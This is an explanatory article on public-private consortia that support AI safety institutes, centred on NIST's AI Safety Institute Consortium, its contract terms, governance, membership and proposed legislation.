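# Public-private consortia that support an AI safety institute

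## What is a consortium for an AI safety institute, and what is it for?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and develops methods and guidance for making them safe. It usually has no power to regulate. A consortium is a standing group of organisations that sign common terms to work with such an institute on a shared programme. The main example is in the United States, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce, founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) in 2023. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. By NIST's count, it has brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST's membership list includes the AI company Cohere, Boeing, Citigroup, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights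 group.

### The institute's work and its lack of power

The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the current administration's term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its duties. Staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do and how it goes wrong, and concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also examine foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, write guidelines with colleagues elsewhere in NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards.

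Nothing on that list allows the institute to order a company to do anything. It tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet.

Part of the reason is political choice. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Another part is that the institute sits within NIST, which measures things and leaves enforcement to others. There is also a technical reason, which would apply even under a government that wanted more rules. A legislator who wants to limit how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous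 advice needs an agreed way of counting dangerous advice, and most properties of AI systems have no agreed measure. NIST wrote in its founding notice for the consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), that it needed "specific improvements in our ability to evaluate and validate AI systems" before organisations could properly apply its existing advice on AI risk.

An institute that cannot fine companies has one advantage over a regulator, since companies risk less by showing it their faults. But it depends on their cooperation, because it has to ask for products to test, whereas a regulator can demand them. Companies can also ignore its guidance if they find it useless. The US institute has too little money to make up for this dependence. It receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

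### Who knows what about a failing system

A hospital might offer its patients a chatbot that recommends an ambulance, an appointment or rest based on the symptom they describe. The chatbot might occasionally recommend rest to someone who is having a heart attack.

The company that built the chatbot can run thousands of test questions through it, and its engineers know that an update last month changed how the model handles vague complaints. Hospital staff know which patients arrived late and what the chatbot had told them. A patients' group hears from people who described chest pain in their second language as "a tight feeling", and from families whose relative stayed at home and never entered the hospital's records. If the institute's staff talked only to the company, they would probably write their test questions in textbook language, and the chatbot might well pass.

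The company in this example is a developer, an organisation that builds AI models or systems. The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers. The hospital is a deployer, because it puts an AI system to work in a product, service or workplace. Patients are users, because they use a deployed system without having built or deployed it. The patients' group is part of civil society, which covers non-profit groups that speak for the public or a part of it, such as consumer, rights, labour and safety organisations. Academic researchers are another group. One organisation can have several of these roles. For example, a developer that sells its own chatbot directly to the public is also a deployer.

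The U.S. Department of Commerce launched the US consortium with a promise, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, to unite "AI creators and users" with academics, researchers in government and industry, and civil society. "Users" here seems to mean mostly organisations that deploy AI. Only organisations can join, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, and the department's description of the members points to large companies, start-ups and "representatives of professions" that already work with AI. A patient or job applicant affected by an AI system can take part only through a group that speaks for them.

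### From a research finding to a binding requirement

An institute and its partners produce several kinds of document, and the differences between them determine who has to comply. People outside the field tend to call all of them standards.

A measurement method is a procedure for getting a result that other people can reproduce. Suppose researchers find that a hospital's chatbot gives good advice when doctors phrase the questions and much worse advice when patients do. To turn that finding about one chatbot into a method, someone has to specify where the questions come from, who judges the answers, how many questions are enough and how to report the uncertainty.

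The number of questions alone can decide the outcome. Say that chatbot A answers 90% of 200 questions correctly and chatbot B answers 86% of a separate 200. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone tends to move it, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about twice that on either side, so A's real lead could be anything from 10 points to slightly less than nothing. A hospital that chose A on this evidence could easily have chosen the worse product. With about 2,000 questions for each chatbot the range shrinks to two points either way, and the same four-point lead would mean something. NIST has taken up this kind of problem in a publication numbered AI 800-3, which argues that tests of language models are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a model for analysing the results.

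Guidance is advice on what to do, and it may recommend a method. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023. NIST (2023) describes it as a voluntary resource to help organisations manage the risks of their AI systems. An agency can publish guidance on its own authority, though it commonly asks for comments first. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", which is roughly the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help.

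A voluntary consensus standard is a technical standard that interested parties agree on through open and balanced procedures, which prevent a group such as manufacturers from outvoting everyone else. In the United States, private organisations run most of this process. A government agency can take part and supply the starting text, but it does not control the result. One of the consortium's six current task groups is to write "zero drafts", NIST's term for preliminary standards that are as thorough as possible and written with help from interested parties. These drafts cover how to test whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. They then go into the private process, where a committee can rewrite them.

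Even a finished standard is not binding until someone with power over a supplier adopts it. The hospital could require in its next purchasing contract that any chatbot pass the standard test on questions in patients' own words, and a supplier whose product failed would be in breach. A legislature or regulator could require every supplier to meet the same standard by citing it in a rule.

The full route is from a finding to a method, then to guidance, then to a consensus standard, and finally to a contract or a law. A large buyer can also adopt a method directly, and the US government has moved in that direction as a customer. According to NIST, the institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement. Plenty of work stops early because a finding fails to replicate or no committee wants the draft.

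### Four things the institute wants from outsiders

The institute needs help at every stage of that route, most obviously with expertise. In the founding notice, NIST named 17 fields in which members might contribute, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits), economic analysis, and the study of how people and AI systems work together. No small government office employs specialists in all of these, and some of the relevant knowledge barely exists outside a handful of organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, was an early member. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a launch statement on NIST's website that she wanted to help advance "AI evaluation science as a field and practice".

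The institute also wants access to models and data. Researchers can learn something by questioning a public chatbot, but they learn more from a version without safety filters or from records of how real people used it. The consortium does not guarantee access to models. NIST asked members for "models, data and/or products", so an organisation could meet the request without handing over a model. Members may state publicly that they collaborate with NIST, but only in wording that NIST has fixed, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Members can work together to try out methods on test systems and prototypes. For the most capable commercial models, the institute relies on its separate voluntary agreements with developers.

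To test the hospital chatbot properly, evaluators would want a mock hospital with invented patient records and a dummy booking system, so that a bad answer harms nobody. Somebody has to build that and pay for the computers. NIST made developing testing environments one of the consortium's nine tasks and asked members for infrastructure and for space to host researchers and workshops.

A consortium can also give the guidance legitimacy with the people who are supposed to use it. No law makes a hospital follow the institute's advice, so the hospital has to believe that the advice is sound and that the people who wrote it understand hospitals. That belief is easier to justify if nurses and patients' groups helped to write the test. Jacob Taylor, an adviser at NIST, made a related point when NIST called for members. He said that because the technology was emerging so quickly, the consortium could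 help the community's approach to safety "evolve alongside" it.

Legitimacy is also the hardest of these benefits to check. An institute can count the models it has received and the test environments that members have built. A list of 280 members is some evidence of interest, but it does not show that any of them changed how they build or buy AI. Members also have their own reasons for joining. They may want to see future standards early, influence them, or simply be associated with a government agency.

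### How a consortium differs from its neighbours

An advisory committee gives advice and then its job is over. The National Academies, which convene expert panels for the US government, describe this work in *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* as a knowledgeable and balanced ad hoc committee providing formal advice on a fixed set of questions. In 2026, President Trump commissioned a report on AI risks from an advisory body, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, ABC News reported. Members of a consortium do the work themselves. They run experiments, share data and draft documents, and they stay on for the next project. The distinction can blur in practice, because an organisation that only attends meetings and comments on drafts is really giving advice.

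A consortium contains organisations whose interests conflict, and a government agency sets its programme. A trade association, by contrast, represents and answers to one industry. Its staff may do good technical work, but its members pay them to advance the industry's interests. Trade associations can belong to a consortium. BSA | The Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association are both on NIST's list, alongside civil society groups that may well disagree with them about what a safe product is.

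Unlike a regulator, a consortium cannot compel companies to follow rules. Members of the US consortium accept obligations to NIST under a research contract, but they do not promise to follow the guidance they help write, and companies that do not join take on no obligations. Membership also does not certify that a company or its products are safe, since NIST does not endorse the products that members use in the work.

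### The US institute and consortium, 2023 to 2026

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and NIST published the consortium's founding notice the next day. More than 600 organisations sent letters of interest, and by 8 February 2024 the consortium had over 200 members, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); it stayed within NIST. On 29 May 2026, NIST announced the consortium's present name and invited new members. The institute's name changed again after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence",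 as Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By 12 October, Reuters had used the abbreviation CAISSI in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Earlier documents and parts of the institute's website still use CAISI. The consortium has kept "AI" in its title, although NIST's invitation to join, updated on 20 October, now refers to a measurement science for super intelligence.

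## How was the US consortium set up, and what do its members sign?

NIST opened the consortium to applicants on 2 November 2023 with a two-page notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Any organisation with expertise, data, models or products to contribute could send a letter of interest. Those NIST selected then signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory does joint research with outsiders without paying them. Most of the differences between this consortium and an ordinary committee, including who makes the decisions and who may talk about the results, come from that contract.

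### The call for members

The letter could be very short. NIST asked for an address, a contact person and answers to three questions: what role the organisation would play, what specific expertise it would bring, and what products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST told applicants to leave out trade secrets, because it would not treat anything in a letter as confidential. The current application form has the same questions, and NIST estimates that it takes about five minutes to complete.

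NIST did not ask who funded an applicant or whom it spoke for. It promised to select organisations that sent complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. But it also said that work would start once it had enough letters "to address all the necessary components and capabilities", and these two criteria could conflict. If the first hundred letters had all come from software companies, selecting by order of arrival would have favoured them even though the consortium still lacked nurses and psychologists. In the notice, NIST set no quota for any group and gave no procedure for filling such a gap.

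In its press release, NIST asked for letters by 2 December 2023 and announced a workshop on 17 November for interested organisations. It ultimately accepted letters until 15 January 2024, 75 days in all, and counted over 600. On 8 February, 24 days after the window closed, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a consortium of more than 200 members, including state and local governments. NIST could hardly have moved that fast if each organisation had negotiated its own contract.

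The first membership list, from NIST (2024), includes Amazon.com, Anthropic and Apple, and much smaller bodies such as the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the main US federation of trade unions, was then only a provisional member. More organisations from the same pool of applicants joined later, and in slides from March 2026 NIST (2026) put the total at over 290, roughly half the number of letters. The published totals do not show how many applicants NIST refused and how many decided against joining after reading the contract.

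According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), last updated in June 2025, the consortium was closed to new letters. NIST did not reopen it until May 2026, when it changed the consortium's name.

### The fee and the work

NIST's December 2023 template for the contract requires each member to pay $1,000 a year and make an intellectual contribution. Members receive no federal money. This is true of all cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), because the law that authorises them lets a laboratory contribute staff, facilities and equipment to joint research but not funds.

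The $1,000 annual fee is low by NIST's standards. NIST's *Flow Cytometry Standards Consortium* (2020) set a minimum of $25,000 a year, or in-kind contributions of the same value, for a group working on measuring cells used in gene and cell therapies. If all 290 members of the AI consortium paid their fee, NIST would collect $290,000 a year, about 3% of the AI institute's $10 million budget. At $25,000 each, it would collect $7.25 million. The AI fee therefore cannot be mainly for raising money. It may deter organisations that only want to put NIST's name on their website, although $1,000 is a low price for that as well.

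NIST needed the members' labour more than their fees. When the consortium launched, VentureBeat reported that it was unclear where the institute's funding would come from. A bipartisan group of senators had asked for $10 million, but the institute was not certain to get it. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, told the outlet that "this is an unfunded mandate via the executive order", referring to the order in which President Biden had assigned NIST its new AI duties. A contract that obliges 200 organisations to contribute work is one way to cope with a lack of funding. But the members with the most staff to spare will tend to do the most work, and people who write the first draft of a test usually have a large say in what it measures.

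### Who makes the decisions

Members do the research in working groups, which have steering committees. NIST's consortium manager has final authority over all of them. For example, a steering committee can recommend that its group test medical chatbots before legal ones, but the manager can decide otherwise.

This does not reflect any special distrust of AI companies. NIST's contract for another of its consortia sets up a steering committee drawn from every member, with one-year terms. The committee helps plan and coordinate the research, but "the NIST Consortium Manager shall have final authority in all decisions".

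The consortium has no binding votes, so a large company gains no formal control by having allies in it, and civil society groups cannot outvote the companies. Members can still have informal influence, because a manager with little money and many volunteers has good reason to keep the most productive volunteers happy, even if a clause settles who has final authority.

### Secrets, results and inventions

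The template allows members to share proprietary information (information that a company owns and keeps from its competitors) and sets rules for handling it. In another NIST consortium's contract, NIST and the members agree not to exchange any proprietary information.

A total ban would have been simpler, but it would have kept out some of the most useful evidence. For example, a developer's record of how its chatbot failed in internal testing is commercially sensitive, but it is also useful to anyone designing a better test. CRADA law gives companies some protection by forbidding the laboratory to disclose trade secrets it obtains from a partner, but it gives them little protection from the other members. The consortium has 290 organisations, many of them competitors, so a cautious company lawyer will probably advise sharing as little as possible.

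Members also may not disclose results before NIST publishes them, and publication involves a 30-day review. There are decent reasons for both terms. Early results are often wrong, and a company that scored well in an unfinished test would be tempted to advertise the score as if NIST had endorsed it. A company may also be more willing to let others test its prototype if it knows that a bad result will not immediately become public. The review period gives people time to notice any trade secrets in a draft.

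The drawback is that NIST controls the timing, so a member that finds something alarming has to wait for a government agency whose priorities can change with an election.

Members who sign the template dedicate inventions to the public domain, so anyone can use them, including organisations outside the consortium. Under an ordinary CRADA, a company can often get an option on an exclusive licence to what the laboratory's staff invent, which is a large part of why companies sign such agreements. Exclusive licences would make little sense for measurement methods, because a test that one developer owned and its rivals had to pay to use would be unlikely to become a common standard. The public-domain rule avoids that problem and much of the haggling over ownership, but it also gives a member with a potentially valuable idea a reason to develop it elsewhere.

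### What the contract leaves out

The template excludes national-security testing of specific models. For example, members could work under the CRADA on a general method for checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous help with chemical weapons, but they could not use the agreement to run that check on a particular company's model for national-security purposes.

The institute tests models under separate agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first of these in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. In the March 2026 slides, NIST says such agreements provide privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the company's terms of service so that testers can try to break through its safeguards. According to the same slides, the consortium CRADA and similar contracts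 provide private benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and proprietary data. Joining the consortium therefore gives a university no right to see how the most capable unreleased models performed.

### How the terms can change

The agreement is set to end in 2029, but NIST may terminate it earlier. NIST may also impose amendments, as long as they are identical for all members. This requirement protects small members from getting worse terms than large ones, but it also means that no member can expect to negotiate an exception.

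NIST used amendments in 2026 when it gave the consortium a new name and direction. In the press release, NIST said that existing members "must sign an amendment", but in the Federal Register notice of the same day, NIST (2026) said that they "may be asked to sign".

It is unclear whether members still pay the $1,000. NIST sent the amendment to members but does not appear to have published it. The press release does not mention a fee, and neither do the current application page and FAQ. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the notice, says there is "no cost to join". But it identifies no provision that abolishes the fee, so the claim may be based only on the absence of a stated price.

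The absence of a fee in the notice is only weak evidence that there is none. The founding notice of 2023 did not mention a fee either, and the contract that followed charged one. NIST did state a price in its notice for the cell-measurement consortium, but that was not its practice with this one. An applicant would be wise to budget for $1,000 until it has seen a contract without the charge.

### One contract, two very different members

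Suppose a patients' group with five employees and a $500,000 annual budget joins the consortium. The developer of the hospital chatbot from the earlier example, which has thousands of employees and $5 billion in revenue, also joins. Both sign the 2023 terms and join a working group that wants to test medical chatbots on questions in patients' own words.

The fee is 0.2% of the group's budget and 0.00002% of the developer's revenue, so it matters little to either. Staff time costs the group far more. If an employee who costs $100,000 a year spends one day a week on the consortium, the group gives up $20,000, or 4% of its budget. The developer could send ten people full-time with little effect on its finances.

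The group contributes 300 descriptions of symptoms collected from patients, with names removed. The developer contributes a prototype and some internal records of earlier failures, which it shares as proprietary information. Neither receives money. The group sees evidence it could not have obtained by questioning the public chatbot, and it can help shape a test that hospitals might require. The developer gets 300 questions its engineers would not have thought of, and it learns early how its product might be judged.

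If the developer and the patients' group invent a way to score vague answers, the method goes into the public domain. In theory they benefit equally, but the developer can be using the method in its own testing system within weeks. The patients' group has no testing system, so it benefits only if the chatbots get better.

Suppose the prototype gives dangerous advice on 4% of questions in textbook language and on 15% of questions in patients' words. The patients' group wants to warn hospitals immediately, but the contract requires it to wait until NIST publishes. The developer has to wait too, so it cannot advertise the 4%. The restriction is still harder on the group, which exists to warn people, than on the company, which loses nothing by keeping quiet about the 15%.

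The ban applies to results of the consortium's research, so the group could presumably put its own questions to the public version of the chatbot, outside the consortium, and publish what it found. It would have to avoid using an unpublished scoring method or anything it had learned from the developer's records.

NIST has also narrowed what members may say about the consortium. At the launch in February 2024, it published enthusiastic statements that members had written themselves, including one from the head of AIandYou, a small non-profit. The 2026 amendment holds members to NIST's fixed wording. According to NIST, members may repost its announcements, but they must send the draft of any opinion article to the consortium's staff, who clear it with NIST's press office. The contract must also name every person who takes part, even those who only help informally. Large companies have staff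 to handle such procedures, but in a group of five, the person who writes the article probably also has to negotiate its clearance, on top of their regular work.

### Why not an advisory committee?

Advisory committees gave NIST another well-established way to hear from outsiders. Six months before NIST announced the consortium, its *Request for Nominations for Members To Serve on National Institute of Standards* (2023) invited candidates for eleven existing committees at NIST and a sister agency, including one on earthquake hazards.

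The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs such committees. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) defines an advisory committee broadly, as any committee, panel, task force or similar group that an agency has "established or utilized" to obtain advice or recommendations, unless all its members are federal employees or one of two national academies created it. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), every meeting must be open to the public, and the agency must announce it beforehand in the Federal Register.

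*The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) explains that an advisory committee's members must also have a fair balance of viewpoints for its job. An agency that creates a committee on its own authority must submit a plan for choosing members from a cross-section of people who are affected by the subject, interested in it or qualified to discuss it. It must also explain why it could not get the same help from its own staff, an existing committee or something simpler, such as a public hearing. Congress adopted these rules partly because it feared that private interests would influence officials in closed meetings.

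The consortium's contract has no equivalent of the balance plan, and admitting members first come, first served can produce balance only by chance. If a patients' group sat on an advisory committee with nine companies and no other patients, it could object, and the agency would have to justify the committee's makeup under the Act. In the consortium, the group could still complain, but it would have no comparable rule to cite.

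The Act might still apply to the consortium. Stuessy and Marchsteiner report that an agency "utilizes" a committee when it actually manages or controls it, and NIST's manager plainly controls the consortium. The case for an exemption therefore has to rest on what the members do. They carry out research, and the Act's regulations exempt groups that meet only to exchange facts or to give advice as individuals. But when a working group agrees on a draft and gives it to NIST as the basis for official guidance, that looks a lot like a recommendation.

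Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that the head of the agency or a court often has to settle such questions case by case. Congress can also settle them in advance, as when it exempted an anti-fraud partnership of health insurers, public agencies and others from the Advisory Committee Act. In its founding notice for the AI consortium, NIST relied on its power to sign CRADAs and did not mention the Act.

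NIST promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". By April 2024 a journalist had used freedom-of-information law to request the records of its steering committee and working groups (Feathers, 2024, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*), and NIST released some documents in an interim response. Two years later, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The current application page does not include the phrase "open and transparent". NIST says there that it will make the full list of activities, goals and outcomes available to members.

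An advisory committee would probably have left a better public record, but it could only have given advice. NIST prepared the March 2026 slides for one such committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, and ended them by asking how it should engage outsiders. A developer would also hesitate to bring a faulty prototype to a meeting that is open to the public by default, even though the Act lets agencies close some meetings.

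### And why not an independent non-profit?

A non-profit with its own board could have avoided several of the contract's restrictions. It could accept grants and pay the patients' group for its time. It could publish on its own schedule, and a new administration could not rename it or rewrite its members' terms. If the government did not manage or control it, the Advisory Committee Act would not apply, so its openness would depend on the board's own rules.

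America's DataHub Consortium, which works with the US government, falls in between. Under its *ADC Consortium Membership Agreement* (2022), an outside firm manages the consortium. Members nominate and elect a technical advisory committee from among themselves. The firm has a permanent seat on the committee, which meets government representatives from time to time. Members can also respond to invitations to bid for work. They have more say over their own representation than members of the AI consortium do, while the government is further from the day-to-day decisions.

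Distance from the government has drawbacks for a body meant to support a government institute. NIST's staff could not direct the research, and they might be reluctant to base official guidance on tests they had not supervised. The organisations best able to fund the non-profit are the large developers whose products it would be testing. It would also lack the legal protection that CRADA partners get for trade secrets they give to a federal laboratory. In the hospital example, an independent non-profit could have published the 15% failure rate as soon as it had checked the figures, but for that reason the developer might never have let it test the prototype.

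## Which groups should belong, and how should they be chosen?

A consortium can test only for failures that at least one member knows about, and its tests change little unless at least one member can use them. Every group that could contribute this knowledge or use the tests also has an interest in the results, so there are arguments for and against admitting each one.

### Companies that build AI

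Frontier developers know things that outsiders cannot learn by prompting a finished model, such as which failures appeared during training, which fixes kept working, and what an unreleased model can do. Without these developers in the consortium, the institute could easily spend a year on a test for a problem that the newest models no longer have.

In return, companies want a say in how people will judge their products. An Amazon executive came close to admitting this in NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, a collection of members' statements, when he described joining as a way to "help inform international standards in the interest of our customers". The main deterrent is the risk of revealing secrets to rivals in the same working groups. Many companies joined anyway, and *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among the first members.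 They risked little, because a member can meet its obligations without handing over a model.

AI developers that join the consortium would help write the tests used on their own systems. This conflict of interest is a better reason to limit their influence than to exclude them, because a test written without any developer may be impossible to run on real systems.

Smaller developers know what a test costs a company that has no testing department. Suppose doctors score a chatbot's answers at $20 each and the test needs 2,000 answers. The test then costs $40,000, which is 0.0008% of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion and 4% for a start-up that earns $1 million. A working group made up only of large companies might not notice that its test was too expensive for small ones, and some members might not object. Senators anticipated this problem in a 2024 bill on the institute. They wanted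 standards with "appropriate variations in approach depending on the size of the entity", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary*.

Small companies also want publicity. Backpack Healthcare described itself in its statement as "the only pediatric mental health company" in the consortium. The main problem for small companies is time, because an engineer who spends a day a week on the consortium has less time for the product.

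### Organisations that deploy AI, and the people who use it

A deployer, such as a hospital, knows what happens after an AI system gives an answer. It can find out whether nurses check a chatbot's advice and how long patients wait when the chatbot recommends an appointment. The hospital wants a test that it can write into a purchasing contract, and perhaps another party to share responsibility if the product still fails. But its most useful evidence is a record of its own mistakes, and if it shares its records of patients whom the chatbot wrongly sent home, they could be used against it in a lawsuit.

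A consortium should not treat deployers as representatives of their customers. For example, a hospital that saves money when its chatbot recommends fewer ambulances cannot be relied on to speak for a patient with chest pain.

When a patient asks an AI system a question, only she knows what she meant and what she did after reading the answer. She cannot join the consortium as an individual, because NIST admits only legal entities. The rule also excludes independent researchers and unincorporated online patient groups. NIST needs members that can sign a contract and be held to it, and millions of users could not sit in working groups anyway.

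The rule that the contract must name even informal helpers may do more harm here. On a strict reading, a patients' group that asked twenty patients to write test questions for a working group would have to name all twenty in a federal contract, and many would probably decline.

### Evaluators and academics

Independent evaluators test other organisations' systems, so they are among the few who have seen several developers' products fail. They want others to adopt their methods, some of them for commercial reasons. Citadel AI, a Japanese start-up in the consortium, makes software for testing AI systems and looked forward to "contributing our technology and expertise". A company would profit considerably if NIST's guidance described a procedure that its software already performs. Evaluators that rely on developers for fees or access also have a reason to judge them leniently.

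Academics usually have no product to sell, and they bring methods from fields such as psychometrics that have worked on measurement for a century. But a researcher may prefer a novel method to one that a hospital can use. Academics also want data and publications, so the consortium's publication rules are a serious deterrent. A doctoral student who needs a paper to graduate cannot wait indefinitely for a government agency, and an evaluator that builds its reputation by publishing has a similar problem. Universities also have high turnover of staff and students, and NIST does not let a new team member take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming that person.

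### Civil society and workers

Civil society groups know about harms that companies have no record of, but these groups can have little in common with one another. Two members, the Center for AI Safety and Benefits Data Trust, could not stand in for each other. The Center for AI Safety develops ways to measure and improve the safety of AI systems, while Benefits Data Trust wrote about people who depend on social programmes.

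Joining takes staff time and also puts these groups' reputations at risk. NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against members whose statements about the consortium go beyond its fixed wording. In 2026 it also widened the consortium's focus to include "economically beneficial adoption" of AI. A rights group that opposes any use of AI to screen job applicants would be lending its name to that aim, and it could not publicly dissent as a member, so it may well prefer to stay outside and criticise.

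Some engineers would be happy with that, because groups without technical staff can slow the work down by asking for explanations and reopening questions that the engineers thought they had settled. But these groups know the harms, and a fast test is worth little if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose 10,000 patients a month use the hospital chatbot, and it fails at the same rates as before, 4% on textbook questions and 15% on patients' own. Engineers working alone might finish a textbook-language test in three months and tell the hospital to expect 400 dangerous answers a month. With patients involved, the work might take six months, but the estimate would be 1,500. The longer test delays the hospital once, by three months, while relying on the quicker one would underestimate the danger by 1,100 answers every month.

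This reply is weaker for other tasks. A patients' group adds little when statisticians are choosing how to calculate a margin of error, and it would add little to the chemical and biological security group that NIST is restarting, where specialists understand the harm best. A patients' group is most useful at the beginning, when somebody has to decide what counts as a bad answer and where the questions come from.

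Workers often know how a system fails in practice because they work around its mistakes. A nurse who has learned to ring every patient a chatbot told to rest unintentionally hides the chatbot's failure rate from the hospital and the developer. Her union would want a say in how the hospital uses AI, but it might worry that improving the chatbot would help the hospital replace her. The union's interest in protecting jobs could also bias it towards finding fault with the chatbot, though the developer has at least as strong a reason to find no fault.

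### State and foreign governments

State agencies buy and run AI systems, and a state can require a test by law or as a condition of purchase. California's technology department joined the consortium while the state's agencies were developing their own guidelines, which the department said would inform "whether and how State agencies deploy" generative AI. The power to set such requirements makes state officials valuable members, but developers may be less candid in front of officials who could help write future laws. Some public bodies may also lack the legal authority to sign a CRADA. NIST can offer them a different agreement, but it does not have to.

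NIST encourages organisations outside the United States to apply. They can contribute test questions in other languages and experience with other legal systems, and they want American methods to be compatible with those they use at home. The risk is that sensitive results could reach a hostile government. NIST screens every applicant before offering a contract, although its FAQ does not list the criteria.

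### Who joined the US consortium

Members' published statements give a rough picture of the mix. NIST's page has statements from 32 organisations, which run alphabetically from Adobe to Credo AI. The table below lists each organisation once, under its main role.

| Main role | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | Adobe, Altana, Alteryx, Amazon, AMD, Autodesk, Canva, Casepoint, Cisco, Civic Hacker |
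| Universities | 6 | Albany, American University's business school, Atlanta University Center's data science initiative, Capitol Technology, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell |
| Evaluators and makers of testing or governance tools | 5 | Apollo Research, BABL AI, Citadel AI, Credo AI, METR |
| Deployers | 4 | Backpack Healthcare, Booz Allen Hamilton, BP, Cleveland Clinic |
| Non-profit groups and think tanks | 4 | AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, Center for a New American Security, Center for AI Safety |
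| Industry associations | 2 | Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, BSA |
| State government | 1 | California |

Some of these choices are debatable. Backpack Healthcare, for example, both builds models and uses them in care, so it could move to the first row. About half of the 32 are commercial companies however they are sorted. Only AIandYou and Benefits Data Trust seem to work mainly on behalf of the wider public, and none of the 32 is a trade union or a patients' organisation.

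The table covers only members that chose to publish a statement, and only the early part of the alphabet, so the counts may not hold for the whole consortium. For example, none of the 32 members in the table is a union, but the February 2024 membership list provisionally included the AFL-CIO Technology Institute. Anthropic and Apple were also on that list but are not in the table.

Crouse noticed that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, was missing from the full list of members. She did not report whether it had applied. The Center for AI Safety and METR work on similar risks and did join, so the institute's focus on those risks probably did not keep it out.

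### How Congress would fix the membership by law

NIST chose to create the consortium and could close it or change who belongs. Members of Congress have proposed changing this, and four of their texts are compared here. The earliest is a Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (archived copy, AGORA, 2024). The House alternative was the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). Senators followed with the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), and in June 2026 two House members released a much longer draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026).

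| Proposal | Groups named | Deadline for a consortium | Consultation and reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, April 2024 | Academic or research communities, federal laboratories, industry (including developers, deployers and users), civil society | 180 days after enactment | Consultation at least quarterly; one report within two years | Lapsed |
| House bill, September 2024 | Academic or research communities, federal laboratories, industry, civil society | None | One report within two years | Passed committee, then lapsed |
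| Senate bill, February 2026 | As in the 2024 Senate bill, plus evaluators | 180 days after enactment | Consultation at least quarterly; yearly reports | In committee in July 2026 |
| House draft, June 2026 | No consortium; agencies, private companies and other stakeholders at the director's choice | None | Meetings twice a year | Parts introduced as separate bills |

The first Senate bill gave NIST a year to establish the institute but only 180 days to establish the consortium that was supposed to support it. The 2026 version allows 90 days for the institute, so that the institute comes first.

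None of the three bills with a consortium says how many members each group should have or who should choose them, so NIST could satisfy any of them with 200 software companies and one think tank. The definitions are also narrower than they look. The 2024 Senate bill counts "users" among the "companies of all sizes" that make up private industry, so a patients' group would have to join as civil society. Both Senate bills ask for civil society "with expertise in matters relating to artificial intelligence", and an official could decide that a patients' group's knowledge of patients does not count. No version of the consortium clause names workers. The June 2026 draft does guarantee labour organisations a place, but at a workshop on employment data, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

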